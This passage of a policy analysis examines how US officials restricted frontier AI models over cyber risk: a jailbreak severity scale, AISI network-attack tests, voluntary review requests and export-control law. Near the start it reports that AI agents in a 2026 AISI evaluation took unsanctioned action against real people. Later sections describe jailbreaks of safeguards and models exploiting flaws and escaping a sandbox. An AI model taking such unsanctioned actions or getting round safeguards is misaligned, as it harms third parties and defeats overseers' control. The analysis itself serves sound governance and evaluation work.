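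Tests on planted flaws can't show whether a technique could unlock more dangerous capabilities. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that every model the consulting firm tested scored near the maximum on a planted flaw, but all nine frontier models scored zero on a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large software library. If Amazon's examples were as easy as the planted flaw, weaker models would have matched Fable 5 on them whether or not the technique could unlock something worse.

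Mowshowitz proposed an experiment that would test this directly:

1. Choose valuable real-world software with an unrepaired flaw that Mythos found and exploited, and that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not.
2. Ask people who do not know where the flaw is, or what kind it is, to attack the software through Fable 5 using the reported technique.
3. Have others make the same attempt with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and compare the results.

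If the Fable 5 group succeeded where the others failed, the government would have had good reason for alarm, however mild Amazon's examples were. If all the groups did equally badly, the technique would add little to what attackers already had. The testers would need to make repeated attempts on several pieces of software, since one success or failure could be luck. They would also need a sealed environment, because during a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AISI discovered that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

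Such an experiment would probably take days, which matters if the technique is about to spread. The government could ask the developer to pause the model in the meantime. Anthropic's own tests, as the company described them, were more limited and compared models only on the examples in Amazon's report.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

The jailbreak framework that Anthropic is drafting with other companies began on 30 June as four criteria. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a fuller version that it called an early draft. It adds a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which runs from CJS-0 (informative) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below.

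Two hypothetical cases illustrate the criteria. In the mild case, someone posts a prompt that gets a model to point out one old flaw that free scanning tools already detect in an outdated program. In the serious case, the posted prompt gets a model to find unknown flaws in many kinds of widely used software and write working attacks on the first try, at a level no other available tool can match.

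| Criterion | What it measures | Mild case | Grave case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the attacker gets beyond existing tools | Zero, because free scanners find the same flaw | Highest score, because the output matches an expert's work and has no substitute |
| Breadth | How many distinct targets or kinds of attack the technique works on | Zero, because it works on a single flaw | Highest score |
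| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into an attack | High, because one prompt is enough | Highest score |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Highest score, because it is public | Highest score, because it is public |
| Severity | | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

The mild case stays at CJS-0 even though anyone can find and use the prompt, because a zero for capability gain ends the scoring. In all other cases, the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. If the discoverer of the grave jailbreak had told only the developer, discoverability would have scored zero and the total would have been lower.

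The assessor may raise the provisional level but never lower it. They may raise it if the model has produced something dangerous in itself, such as a critical new flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak rarely works. They may also raise it if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another.

The fuller draft also refines the criteria. A technique that produces many wrong answers now scores lower for capability gain, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the right ones. The draft also separates skill in hacking, which belongs under capability gain, from skill in prompting AI models, which belongs under ease of weaponization.

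Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, became public in December 2021. Anthropic uses it to show how a jailbreak's severity depends on timing. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, since Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. Officials should therefore date each severity score and repeat the comparison with other tools as other models improve.

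Anthropic drafted this framework while the government was judging one of the company's products, and the framework favours Anthropic's side of the argument. On the company's test results, Amazon's finding would probably score zero for capability gain and go no further. Anthropic's partners Amazon, Google and Microsoft also have an interest, since they sell access to its models. The criteria still match the questions an official would need to ask, and the rule against lowering a score limits the developer's discretion. But because so much depends on capability gain, an independent body such as CAISI or UK AISI should measure it, and should test what the technique can achieve as well as what its discoverer tried.

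The draft may also give too little weight to the help jailbreaks offer unskilled attackers. Its top score for capability gain goes to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or speed up experts, but the NCSC's evidence suggests that cheap help with familiar attacks already does damage. Anthropic did not propose a level at which a government should withdraw a model, so officials would still have to set one themselves.

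### What stronger evidence looks like

The clearest recent evidence of a dangerous capability concerns OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both of which the company rates "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

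OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, and confirmed the rating in September. SecurityWeek reports that the model had found two previously unknown flaws on its own, escaped from a browser's sandbox, and chained several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI said the rating required more safeguards before release.

Outside tests supported the finding of a large improvement but also showed limits. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges on a test that uses real software and hardware, compared with 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category, Elite.

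UK AISI then tested both Astra models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. An earlier AISI simulation, The Last Ones, was a small, weakly defended network with a planted attack route. AISI reported that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the aim as testing whether a model can discover and exploit an attack path by itself.

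Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Completed runs in which it solved the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took GPT-6.2 Astra 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen before in its simulated networks. It concluded that the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating.

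This evidence is much stronger than Amazon's demonstration. AISI is independent of the developer, and it repeated the test enough times that luck is an unlikely explanation. If the 12 runs were independent, a model with a success rate below about 78% would have had less than a 5% chance of solving all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure also shows that the test separates stronger models from weaker ones, which tests with planted flaws often don't do.

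The conditions still favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) concludes that the result does not show that a user of the public version could break into a real company. All the runs also took place on one network, so they are better evidence of reliability on that network than of success on others.

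An official deciding whether to withdraw the public model would therefore need separate evidence about its safeguards. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra declined 91.5% of cyber-related jailbreak attempts in its tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. This probably overstates the danger, because a full attack needs many answers and OpenAI can close suspicious accounts. Still, a high refusal rate is weak reassurance when the model could cause severe harm without its safeguards.

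The case for withdrawing a model needs evidence both that the model has a dangerous ability and that the public can reach it. In the Fable 5 case, Amazon showed that a safeguard had failed, but not that the failure made a dangerous ability available. AISI, by contrast, showed a dangerous ability without testing whether the public could reach it.

### Turning the evidence into a decision

An official could use such evidence to decide whether to suspend a model, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose suspension causes 100 units of harm a week through lost work and weaker defence, but prevents 1,000 units a week if the reported danger is real. Suspension is then worthwhile if the probability that the danger is real is at least 100 divided by 1,000, or 10%.

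Suppose the official starts with that 10% probability of danger and orders a test. The test detects 90% of real dangers (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 80% of harmless findings (its specificity). Out of 1,000 such findings, 100 would be dangerous, and the test would detect 90 of them. It would also raise false alarms on 180 of the 900 harmless ones. A positive result therefore raises the probability of danger to 33%, because 90 of the 270 positive results would be real dangers. A negative result lowers it to 1.4%, because 10 of the 730 negative results would be missed dangers.

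The official should then ask how much of the harm would happen anyway. If attackers could cause 80% of it with other models, suspension would prevent only 200 units a week. The threshold would then rise to 100 divided by 200, or 50%, and a positive test would no longer justify suspension.

| Evidence | Probability of real danger | Expected harm prevented per week if no other model helps | Expected harm prevented per week if other models enable 80% |
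|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10% | 100 | 20 |
| Positive test | 33% | 333 | 67 |
| Negative test | 1.4% | 14 | 3 |

Suspension is worthwhile if it prevents expected harm of at least 100. With these numbers, a positive test justifies suspension only if other models enable no more than 70% of the harm. A second positive result would raise the probability that the capability is real to 69%, but only if the second test did not share the first one's errors. Suspension would then be justified even if other models enabled 80% of the harm. Repeating the test with the same planted flaws would add little evidence.

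The official's estimate of the harm matters just as much. If a real danger would cause 10,000 units of harm a week and no other model provided the same help, the threshold for suspension would fall to 1%, and the official should suspend the model even after a negative test. In the dispute over Fable 5, officials stressed the possible damage, while Anthropic focused on what other models already offered.

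The official also has to compare suspension with less disruptive measures. Suppose a new filter does 10 units of harm a week by blocking harmless requests, and prevents 90% of the harm that other models do not already enable. If other models enable 80% of the harm, the filter prevents 180 units, so it is worthwhile if the probability of danger is at least 5.6%. In that case, the official should seek the filter even before testing, although a positive test would not justify suspension.

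## Asking the developer to hold a model back

An official will usually ask a developer to restrict a model before ordering it to, because the developer can agree to a new filter or a short delay over the phone. Either may be worthwhile even when the evidence is too weak to justify suspension. A request also doesn't require a law that covers the model.

### What a request gains and gives up

Officials can make a request within minutes and change its terms daily, adding customers or shortening a delay as test results come in. They can describe a classified finding to a few employees with security clearances, without having to defend it in court. They can also name the companies that may use a model, which avoids the nationality checks that Anthropic could not manage in June.

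The same informality leaves the developer with little protection. Officials do not have to state a standard, keep a record or offer an appeal. Customers may never learn why they lost access, and competitors cannot tell what would prompt a similar request to them. An order at least identifies who decided and on what terms, and a court can review it. A request is suitable when the measure is short and limited and the developer is cooperative. The case for an order is stronger if the developer refuses or the restriction will last for months.

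### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Ten days before the action against Fable 5, President Trump tried to make such cooperation routine by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for early access to models.

The benchmark measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Commerce Department, which contains both BIS and CAISI, has only a consultative role. The benchmark covers only cyber skills, so a model that could help make a biological weapon would not qualify on that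 basis.

A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", whom it and the government choose together. Under the order's wording, this period ends when the partners get the model, although news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. The order sets no interval between the partners' access and the public's.

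The period was a compromise. A draft had proposed 90 days, which industry representatives argued would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. CBS News reported that Trump had postponed signing an earlier version because he thought it might get in the way of the American lead over China.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stops officials from citing the testing scheme as a source of licensing power, but it does not forbid licensing under another law. A separate clause preserves agencies' existing powers, so the Commerce Department could require a licence for Fable 5 without contradicting the order. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer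 could not sue based on the disclaimer alone.

A voluntary scheme can miss dangerous models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

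### The unpublished framework

On 4 August officials showed the framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The White House decided not to publish it, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would receive the details. Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people who attended the briefings.

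According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Officials from several agencies review the models. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. The officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release, which lets testers examine nearly finished safeguards but leaves little time to fix a serious problem.

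The framework excludes open models and expressly places no restrictions on them after release. Mitchell reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) that officials had told companies they were considering extending it to open-weight models. In *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Hoefer told Axios that the framework was never the right tool for Chinese open models. Participation depends on companies wanting to stay in the US government's "good graces", as another source put it, and Chinese developers have little reason to care about that. But the exclusion also covers American open-weight models, for which a review before release matters most.

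Companies that make open models also worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). However, Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, said on LinkedIn that the arrangement "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of closed developers, TechCentral.ie reported.

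Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The government has a reasonable case for hiding the benchmark, since a published threshold could help a developer train a model to score just below it. But it could publish the procedure, including who decides, how long they have and how a developer can object, without revealing any tests. The June order classified the benchmark but not the framework. In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had still not released the framework.

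Little is known about how the government has used the framework since August. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and occasionally slows their release. It also says the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and compares the practice to a secret regulatory regime. It does not name the models or explain whether their developers could have released them anyway, as a voluntary scheme would allow.

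### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The best-documented request came before the framework existed. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and thought it might have to stagger the release. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, OpenAI did not expect the government to approve each customer.

On Wednesday 24 June, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Altman told staff the same day that the company would begin with a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, The Information reported. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A source told Axios that the offices intervened because the model had "Mythos-like"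 capability. OpenAI, however, had rated the model below its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found starting points for an attack but did not produce a working attack.

OpenAI opened the preview on 26 June to about 20 companies. It described them publicly as partners whose participation it had "shared with the government". Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI sent the government names and received feedback, but also that customers needed government clearance. These descriptions differ on whether OpenAI could have admitted a customer over officials' objections. There is no public report that it tried.

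A source told Axios on 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI a green light after further tests by CAISI. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official disputed that the administration had given a green light, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official also cited the June executive order as a bar on mandatory licensing, which overstates what section 3(c) does.

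The denial was correct about OpenAI's legal position, since no known order covered GPT-5.6, but it is harder to reconcile with the approval of individual customers. OpenAI said it had agreed because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", which suggests it expected that refusing would delay the public release further.

### Requests about British testing and cryptography

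In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies test new models before UK AISI did. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that it asked this "because they're American companies". *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) adds that officials wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. Securing systems first is a plausible reason for a short delay, because anyone who tests a model that finds flaws in American software learns about those flaws.

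The companies did not object to the request, and Anthropic limited UK AISI's access to Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which cites Politico for the companies' reaction. By 11 October the US administration had reversed course. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes a broader request, that companies not share new models with UK AISI at all before release. The text of the request has not been published, so outsiders cannot tell which version is right. Either way, the request delayed or removed an independent check on the developers' own tests.

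The cryptography request concerned research as well as products. While testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and the companies reported them to the government. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

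The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause such research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, states that Anthropic had already paused in October and that Google also stopped in November. Reuters' sources said all three companies had paused at the NSA's request, although VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had.

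OpenAI and Anthropic responded publicly on 5 December but did not announce a pause. In the joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they said they had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards against new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Altman sounded more supportive of the government on a podcast the next day, saying officials were right to decide who sees such work.

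The NSA is considering broader restrictions, including security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, limits on what commercial users can do, and a first look for the agency at significant findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would be binding or who would enforce them. The security expert Christopher Soghoian predicted that foreign companies would do the research instead. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The other source warned that foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

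### Whether this is licensing in all but name

Several critics think the government has created a licensing system without admitting it. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that officials were turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, described an "informal" regime without consistent rules or firm limits on state power.

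The administration's defence is that companies remain free to refuse. This differs in law from a licensing system, in which a developer must wait for an official to agree. Under the June order, a developer may release its model even if officials object or say nothing. The companies have also criticised the government's approach in public, and the administration dropped its request about British testing within weeks.

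A developer has little freedom to refuse a request if refusing leads to an order. Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic within hours after it failed to withdraw Fable 5 on request. OpenAI's request came less than two weeks later, so officials did not need to threaten OpenAI for it to understand the risk of refusing. The administration's best evidence that its requests are voluntary would be a developer that declined one, released a model of similar capability and suffered no penalty, but no such case is publicly known.

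The charge therefore seems largely right in practice for closed models at about the level of Mythos, at least for GPT-5.6. OpenAI acted as though it needed permission, but it had no published criteria, deadline or appeal, which a licensing law could provide. The charge is much weaker for open models and less capable closed ones, which the framework appears not to cover. As a remedy, some critics want lighter regulation, while others support bills that would make review mandatory.

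### When pressure becomes coercion

US courts have addressed informal government pressure mainly in cases about free speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles that it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books, but it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask what they had done in response. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, because the distributor had not acted voluntarily and the scheme provided no notice, hearing or court supervision.

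The Court returned to the question in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to go easy on unrelated violations by the insurer Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously allowed the claim to proceed. Officials may criticise and persuade, but they may not coerce a company in order to punish or suppress someone's speech. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering the context, would understand the official to be threatening adverse action. Courts often consider four factors, none of which is decisive alone:

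| Factor | What suggests coercion | The GPT-5.6 request |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Officials demand compliance | OpenAI called it a request, but officials approved individual customers |
| Power over the company | The official can punish a refusal | The two White House offices do not issue export orders, but Lutnick, who had just issued one, also discussed the model with Altman |
| The company's perception | It complies because it fears a penalty | OpenAI disliked the process but expected cooperation to bring an earlier public release |
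| Consequences | The official links refusal to a penalty | No report of an explicit threat, but the Fable order was two weeks old |

On this evidence, OpenAI could argue that it had acted under pressure, but its case would be weaker because no threat has been reported. It would also have to show that the government was targeting speech. Courts have not settled whether giving customers access to an AI model counts as speech, and officials would reply that they were concerned with what GPT-5.6 could do, not the views it expressed. The cryptography request is more open to a legal challenge because it affects research that people would otherwise discuss and publish.

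*Vullo* also left regulators free to enforce valid laws. A warning that the government will use a power it really has, for the purpose Congress intended, may be lawful even if the developer feels forced to comply. The developer's better argument may then be that the power does not cover its model.

Customers would find it harder to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to government pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs had not shown that the pressure, rather than the companies' own policies, was likely to cause them future harm. A business shut out of the GPT-5.6 preview would face a similar difficulty, since OpenAI had expected it might stagger the release anyway.

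A request has probably become an order in practice if the developer cannot proceed without an answer, if officials set a deadline and mention a penalty, or if they keep checking that the developer has complied. An official who wants a request to remain voluntary should put it in writing, with the reasons, an end date and a statement that refusal will not be punished. The official should also keep it separate from decisions about the company's contracts or export licences. If the evidence would justify an order after a refusal, the official should say so and identify the legal power, so that the developer can judge whether the government has it.

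## Stopping a model under US export control law

When Anthropic did not withdraw Fable 5 on request, the Commerce Department turned to export control law, which Congress wrote to keep militarily useful goods and know-how from foreign adversaries. The law let officials act within hours and keep most of their reasons private. But it governs only exports and similar transfers, and it is unclear whether a company exports anything when a foreign customer queries a model that stays on American servers.

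### Items, exports and releases

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) gives the Commerce Department power over "dual-use" items, which have civilian and military applications. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises that power through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The State Department handles weapons under a separate statute. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, writes that policymakers deliberately drafted ECRA broadly, with emerging technologies and China in mind, and that courts tend to uphold agencies' export decisions.

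An item can be a physical good, software or technology. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, such as the engineering drawings for a jet engine. An AI model fits this definition awkwardly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the June letter did not identify which controlled items Anthropic's models were needed for. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and can't have referred to systems like Fable 5.

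To find out whether a company needs a licence, a lawyer works through four questions:

1. Is the item subject to the EAR? Most American items are, whether or not they appear on a control list, but published software and information are not.
2. Is the company exporting it, or making one of the other transfers that the EAR cover?
3. Does a list entry or a notice from BIS require a licence for this item, destination and recipient?
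4. If so, does an exception apply, or will BIS grant a licence?

A company exports an item when it sends or takes it out of the United States in any manner, including over the internet. A "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, called a deemed export, to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Showing controlled designs to a German engineer in California is an export to Germany. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read.

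The June letter required a licence only for exports and the other listed transfers. Most of the legal dispute is about whether Anthropic was making any such transfers.

### Licence requirements by list and by letter

BIS usually imposes a licence requirement by adding an entry to the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and describes the features that bring an item under control. BIS can also require a licence for an unlisted item because of who will receive it or how they will use it.

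BIS has a holding category, 0Y521, for technology too new to have a permanent entry. In January 2020 it used this category for software that helps train neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could do the same for frontier models once it identifies the technical parameters that concern it, so that every developer would know the threshold. But a listing only identifies the item, so it would not settle whether remote use is an export.

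An is-informed letter, like the one Anthropic received, is much faster because the requirement takes effect at once. S&P Global reports that Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress such a letter needs no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review licence applications. This means BIS can impose a requirement more easily than a company can get a licence under it. In his letter, Lutnick told Anthropic to apply through BIS's ordinary online portal and to cite the letter in each application, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The letter had no expiry date and applied until BIS replaced it with another.

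BIS had used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that they typically required licences for dealings with particular customers that might be involved in weapons programmes, and that public restrictions often followed. In the best-known case, Nvidia disclosed in August 2022 that the government now required a licence to export its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia, because of the risk of military use. About six weeks later, BIS published general rules on advanced chips.

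The Nvidia letter covered physical products going to two destinations, and a public rule soon replaced it. The letter to Anthropic covered a hosted service and applied to every foreign person in the world. Lutnick withdrew it without publishing a rule.

### The military-intelligence provision

Lutnick relied partly on section 744.22(b) of the EAR. It lets BIS require a licence for specific exports of any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk of "military-intelligence" use. The user or use must be connected to one of a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The risk can be direct or can come from diversion, in which an item goes to an acceptable customer and ends up with an unacceptable one.

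The provision fits the government's stated concern reasonably well. Mayer Brown thinks the reported offensive abilities of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 give the finding of risk a factual basis. An intelligence service would want a model that finds unknown flaws in software.

The letter's scope is harder to defend. It applied to both a nurse in Canada and a Russian intelligence officer, and Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". Commerce could answer that diversion is unusually easy online, since a Chinese agency can use a front company in Singapore or buy an account from a reseller. Britain's NCSC has since found attackers using illegally resold access to AI models. If Anthropic could not tell who its users were, a restriction on Chinese and Russian users alone would have been easy to evade.

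That answer is partly persuasive, but it would justify a worldwide requirement for almost any online service that an intelligence agency might find useful. The list of countries in section 744.22 would then mean very little. The answer also does not explain why the letter covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, whose identities the company knew. Lutnick exempted those employees for Mythos 5 two weeks later.

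In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding, the technical evaluations behind it and the names of those who had prepared them. They also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

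### The provision on emerging technology

Lutnick's other basis was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), a part of ECRA that directs Commerce to control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It permits "interim controls" before Commerce publishes a full rule. The statute gives informing a person that they need a licence as an example of an interim control, so a letter that does this is the kind of control Congress intended to allow.

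This provision also suits the letter's scope better than section 744.22 does, because it does not depend on a military-intelligence user in a named country. Its difficulty is procedural. The power applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with a period for public comment. In that process, officials have to consider three things:

- how far other countries have developed the technology;
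- how controls would affect its development in the United States;
- how well controls would limit its spread abroad.

These factors would have favoured Anthropic in June. A Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, had matched Fable 5 on the flaws in Amazon's report, which suggests that a control would have kept little from foreign users. Officials might have replied that those flaws were too easy to be a fair test. The process exists partly to settle such disagreements.

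The House members asked whether Commerce had gone through this process. Kessler testified that there had been no interagency review, which suggests that it had not, at least for these two models. His claim that no review was necessary is a fair account of is-informed letters in general, but it leaves out the specific requirements for emerging technology.

Commerce could reply that a new model needs no separate identification because the government flagged AI as an emerging technology years ago. That reading would let Commerce control anything in a very broad field by letter. Commerce could also argue that an interim control is useless in an emergency if it has to wait for months of consultation. This argument is more convincing as policy than as a reading of the statute, which allows interim controls on technologies the government has already identified.

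Citing both provisions does not clearly solve the problem, because BIS needed the letter to take effect quickly and apply worldwide, and each provision supports only one of these. BIS can act without consultation under Section 744.22, but only against a risk involving certain countries. Section 4817 allows worldwide controls, but it first requires a process that BIS seems to have skipped.

### Controlling the weights

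Both provisions apply only if there is an export or a similar transfer. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control: the model's weights, particular outputs, and any access to the model while it runs.

Export control law applies most easily to a model's weights. If Anthropic sent Fable 5's weights to a company in Berlin, or copied them to a data centre abroad to serve customers there, it would be exporting them in the ordinary sense, and BIS could require a licence. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so giving them access does not export the weights.

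A control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees who work directly with them. Rozenshtein warns that it could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that alarmed the government, and that in the long run it would make it hard for American AI companies to recruit abroad.

Even for employees, the result depends on how BIS classifies the weights. If they are technology, giving a foreign engineer access to them in San Francisco is probably a deemed export, as the Harvard Law Review accepts. A developer could argue that weights are more like object code, because computers run them and people cannot read them. The deemed-export rule does not apply to object code. The government has the stronger argument, because BIS put weights under a technology entry when it listed them in 2025.

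### Controlling particular outputs

A model's answer can itself be technology under the EAR. If a foreign user gets a model to explain how to build a cyberattack tool that the EAR control, and the explanation contains information necessary to develop the tool, the provider has sent technology to a foreign person. The technology would clearly have been released, because the user can read it on the screen.

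This theory addresses the actual danger most directly, but it covers only some of the model's answers. The EAR do not control a cooking recipe or a summary of a contract, for example. The provider would need to block the controlled answers or obtain licenses for them while leaving the rest alone, which is roughly what Anthropic was already trying to do with its classifiers.

The June letter instead required a licence for the models themselves, and it named no controlled items that their outputs might help someone build. The Harvard Law Review adds that BIS does not treat potential access to technology as a release, and an answer the model has not yet written gives at most potential access.

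Rozenshtein concludes that a ban on all foreign use would need a preventive justification, namely that the safeguards are too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, so the provider has to stop them all. This argument depends on the technical evidence. If, as Anthropic says, CAISI thought Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, the argument was weak in June. It would be much stronger for a model with a universal jailbreak that testers had reproduced.

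### Controlling access itself

Under the broadest theory, a user's access to the running model is itself the export, regardless of what the model outputs. Mayer Brown reads the June letter this way. The main obstacle to this theory is BIS's own statements on remote computing.

BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR. It issued further opinions in 2011 and 2014, and all three were still on its website in June 2026. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a company could host a program on an American server and let foreigners use it without exporting anything, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

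A 2016 BIS rule also supports the view that using a model does not release its technology. BIS explained that someone who sees an item briefly does not necessarily receive a release of technology. The technology must actually be revealed to them, and theoretical or potential access is not enough. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or source code. The Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release of the model's technology.

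Commerce could respond that users can extract the model's abilities through distillation. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories did this to its models. If a rival can acquire much of a model's value without seeing the weights, giving it access starts to resemble a gradual transfer of the model.

The Harvard Law Review argues that the mere possibility of distillation should not turn every use of a model into a release. It draws a comparison with object code, which BIS excludes from deemed exports even though a skilled programmer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct source code from it. The comparison is weaker for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is still an export. Distillation has also happened in practice, but it takes systematic questioning on a large scale. The risk is therefore a poor reason to stop a foreign student from asking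 one question, though it could support a restriction on bulk use by suspected rivals.

### The government's best argument

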